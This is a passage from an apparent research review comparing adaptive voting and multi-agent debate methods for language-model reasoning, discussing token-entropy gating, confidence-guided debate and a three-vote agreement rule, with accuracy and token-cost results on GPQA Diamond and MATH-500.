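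The other rule uses token entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about each next token. It draws four answers, returns the most common one if the average entropy is low, and otherwise votes over 64. Its accuracy was within 0.1 points of a fixed vote's for both models. The rule failed because a solution averaged 602 tokens, only one of which was the answer, so the average entropy mostly reflected how predictable the prose was. Bahuguna has no comparable explanation for why the agreement rule failed.

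*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* gives a counterexample on the same benchmark. Its program checks only the tokens that contain the answer. If any is uncertain, another agent criticizes the solution and the first agent revises it, with further help if the uncertainty remains. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, this scored 65.2% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 62.7% for a vote over seven answers. On MATH-500 it scored 87.2%, compared with 86.4% for the vote, and used about 1,100 tokens per problem instead of 5,200. These leads are about five questions out of 198 and four out of 500, so the reduction in tokens is better established than the gain in accuracy.

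Part of the difference is that the questions were easier for Gemini, whose vote was right on 62.7% of them, than for Qwen, whose vote was right on 36.9%. The program also used its signal for another purpose, to decide when to seek criticism rather than more votes.

iMAD and Minority Sentinel had both advantages. They read the wording of an answer or a whole debate, and they worked on questions that a single answer or a vote got right at least 70% of the time on average. The three-vote rule had neither, as it used only agreement on questions that the models usually got wrong, and its gains over the better fixed method could be chance. Neither iMAD nor Minority Sentinel has faced a test like Bahuguna's, in which the most common answer is wrong on most questions.
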